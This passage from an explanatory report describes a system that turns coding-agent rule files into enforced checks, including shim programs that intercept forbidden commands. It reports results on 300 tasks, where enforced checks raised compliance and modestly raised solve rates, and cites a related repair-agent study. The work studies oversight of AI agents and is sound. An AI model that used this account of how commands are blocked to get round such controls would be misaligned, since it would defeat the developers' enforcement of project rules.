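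3. A coding agent writes a short program to check each rule in the first three groups and tests it on the project. For design principles, it writes guidelines for a language model to apply.
4. The checks run while the agent works. Forbidden commands fail, and the agent gets a message naming the rule. Violations in the code produce a report that the agent can use to correct them. Design principles produce only warnings.

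The system blocks commands by placing a small program with the same name as the real tool where the computer will find it first. If a project forbids "npm run compile", this program blocks the command and shows the agent what to do instead. It passes other commands to the real tool.

The system often has to turn a prescription into a prohibition, because it can stop a command but cannot make the agent issue one. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking three other package managers. The developer may have meant the rule to apply to only one folder, but the system is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly.

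Sharma's system produced 788 checks for 12 Python projects. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. Human reviewers examined 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real. The 82.8% does not account for violations that the checks missed.

Sharma then had an agent attempt 300 tasks from these projects with the rule file alone, with feedback from a language model acting as critic, and with feedback from the checks.

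| What the agent had | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Rule file and critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Rule file and checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The compliance figures are biased towards the checks, because the same checks that guided the agent also scored its work. The number of solved tasks is a fairer measure, and the improvement over the rule file alone was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The result varied by project. In pylint, which had the most checks (135), the agent solved three of six tasks with the file alone and none with the checks. With so few tasks, this difference could be chance, but strictly enforcing unclear rules could also have caused it.

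Enforcing a check can help more than only showing the agent its result. *EviACT* (2026) compared two versions of a program-repair agent on 300 tasks. Both ran the same checks, such as whether the code compiled, and showed the agent the results. The version that stopped the agent from moving to the next stage after a failed check solved 81.0% of tasks, while the version that let it continue solved 72.7%. Those checks test whether a repair works, so the result may not apply to rules about style or permissions, which an agent can break and still solve the task.
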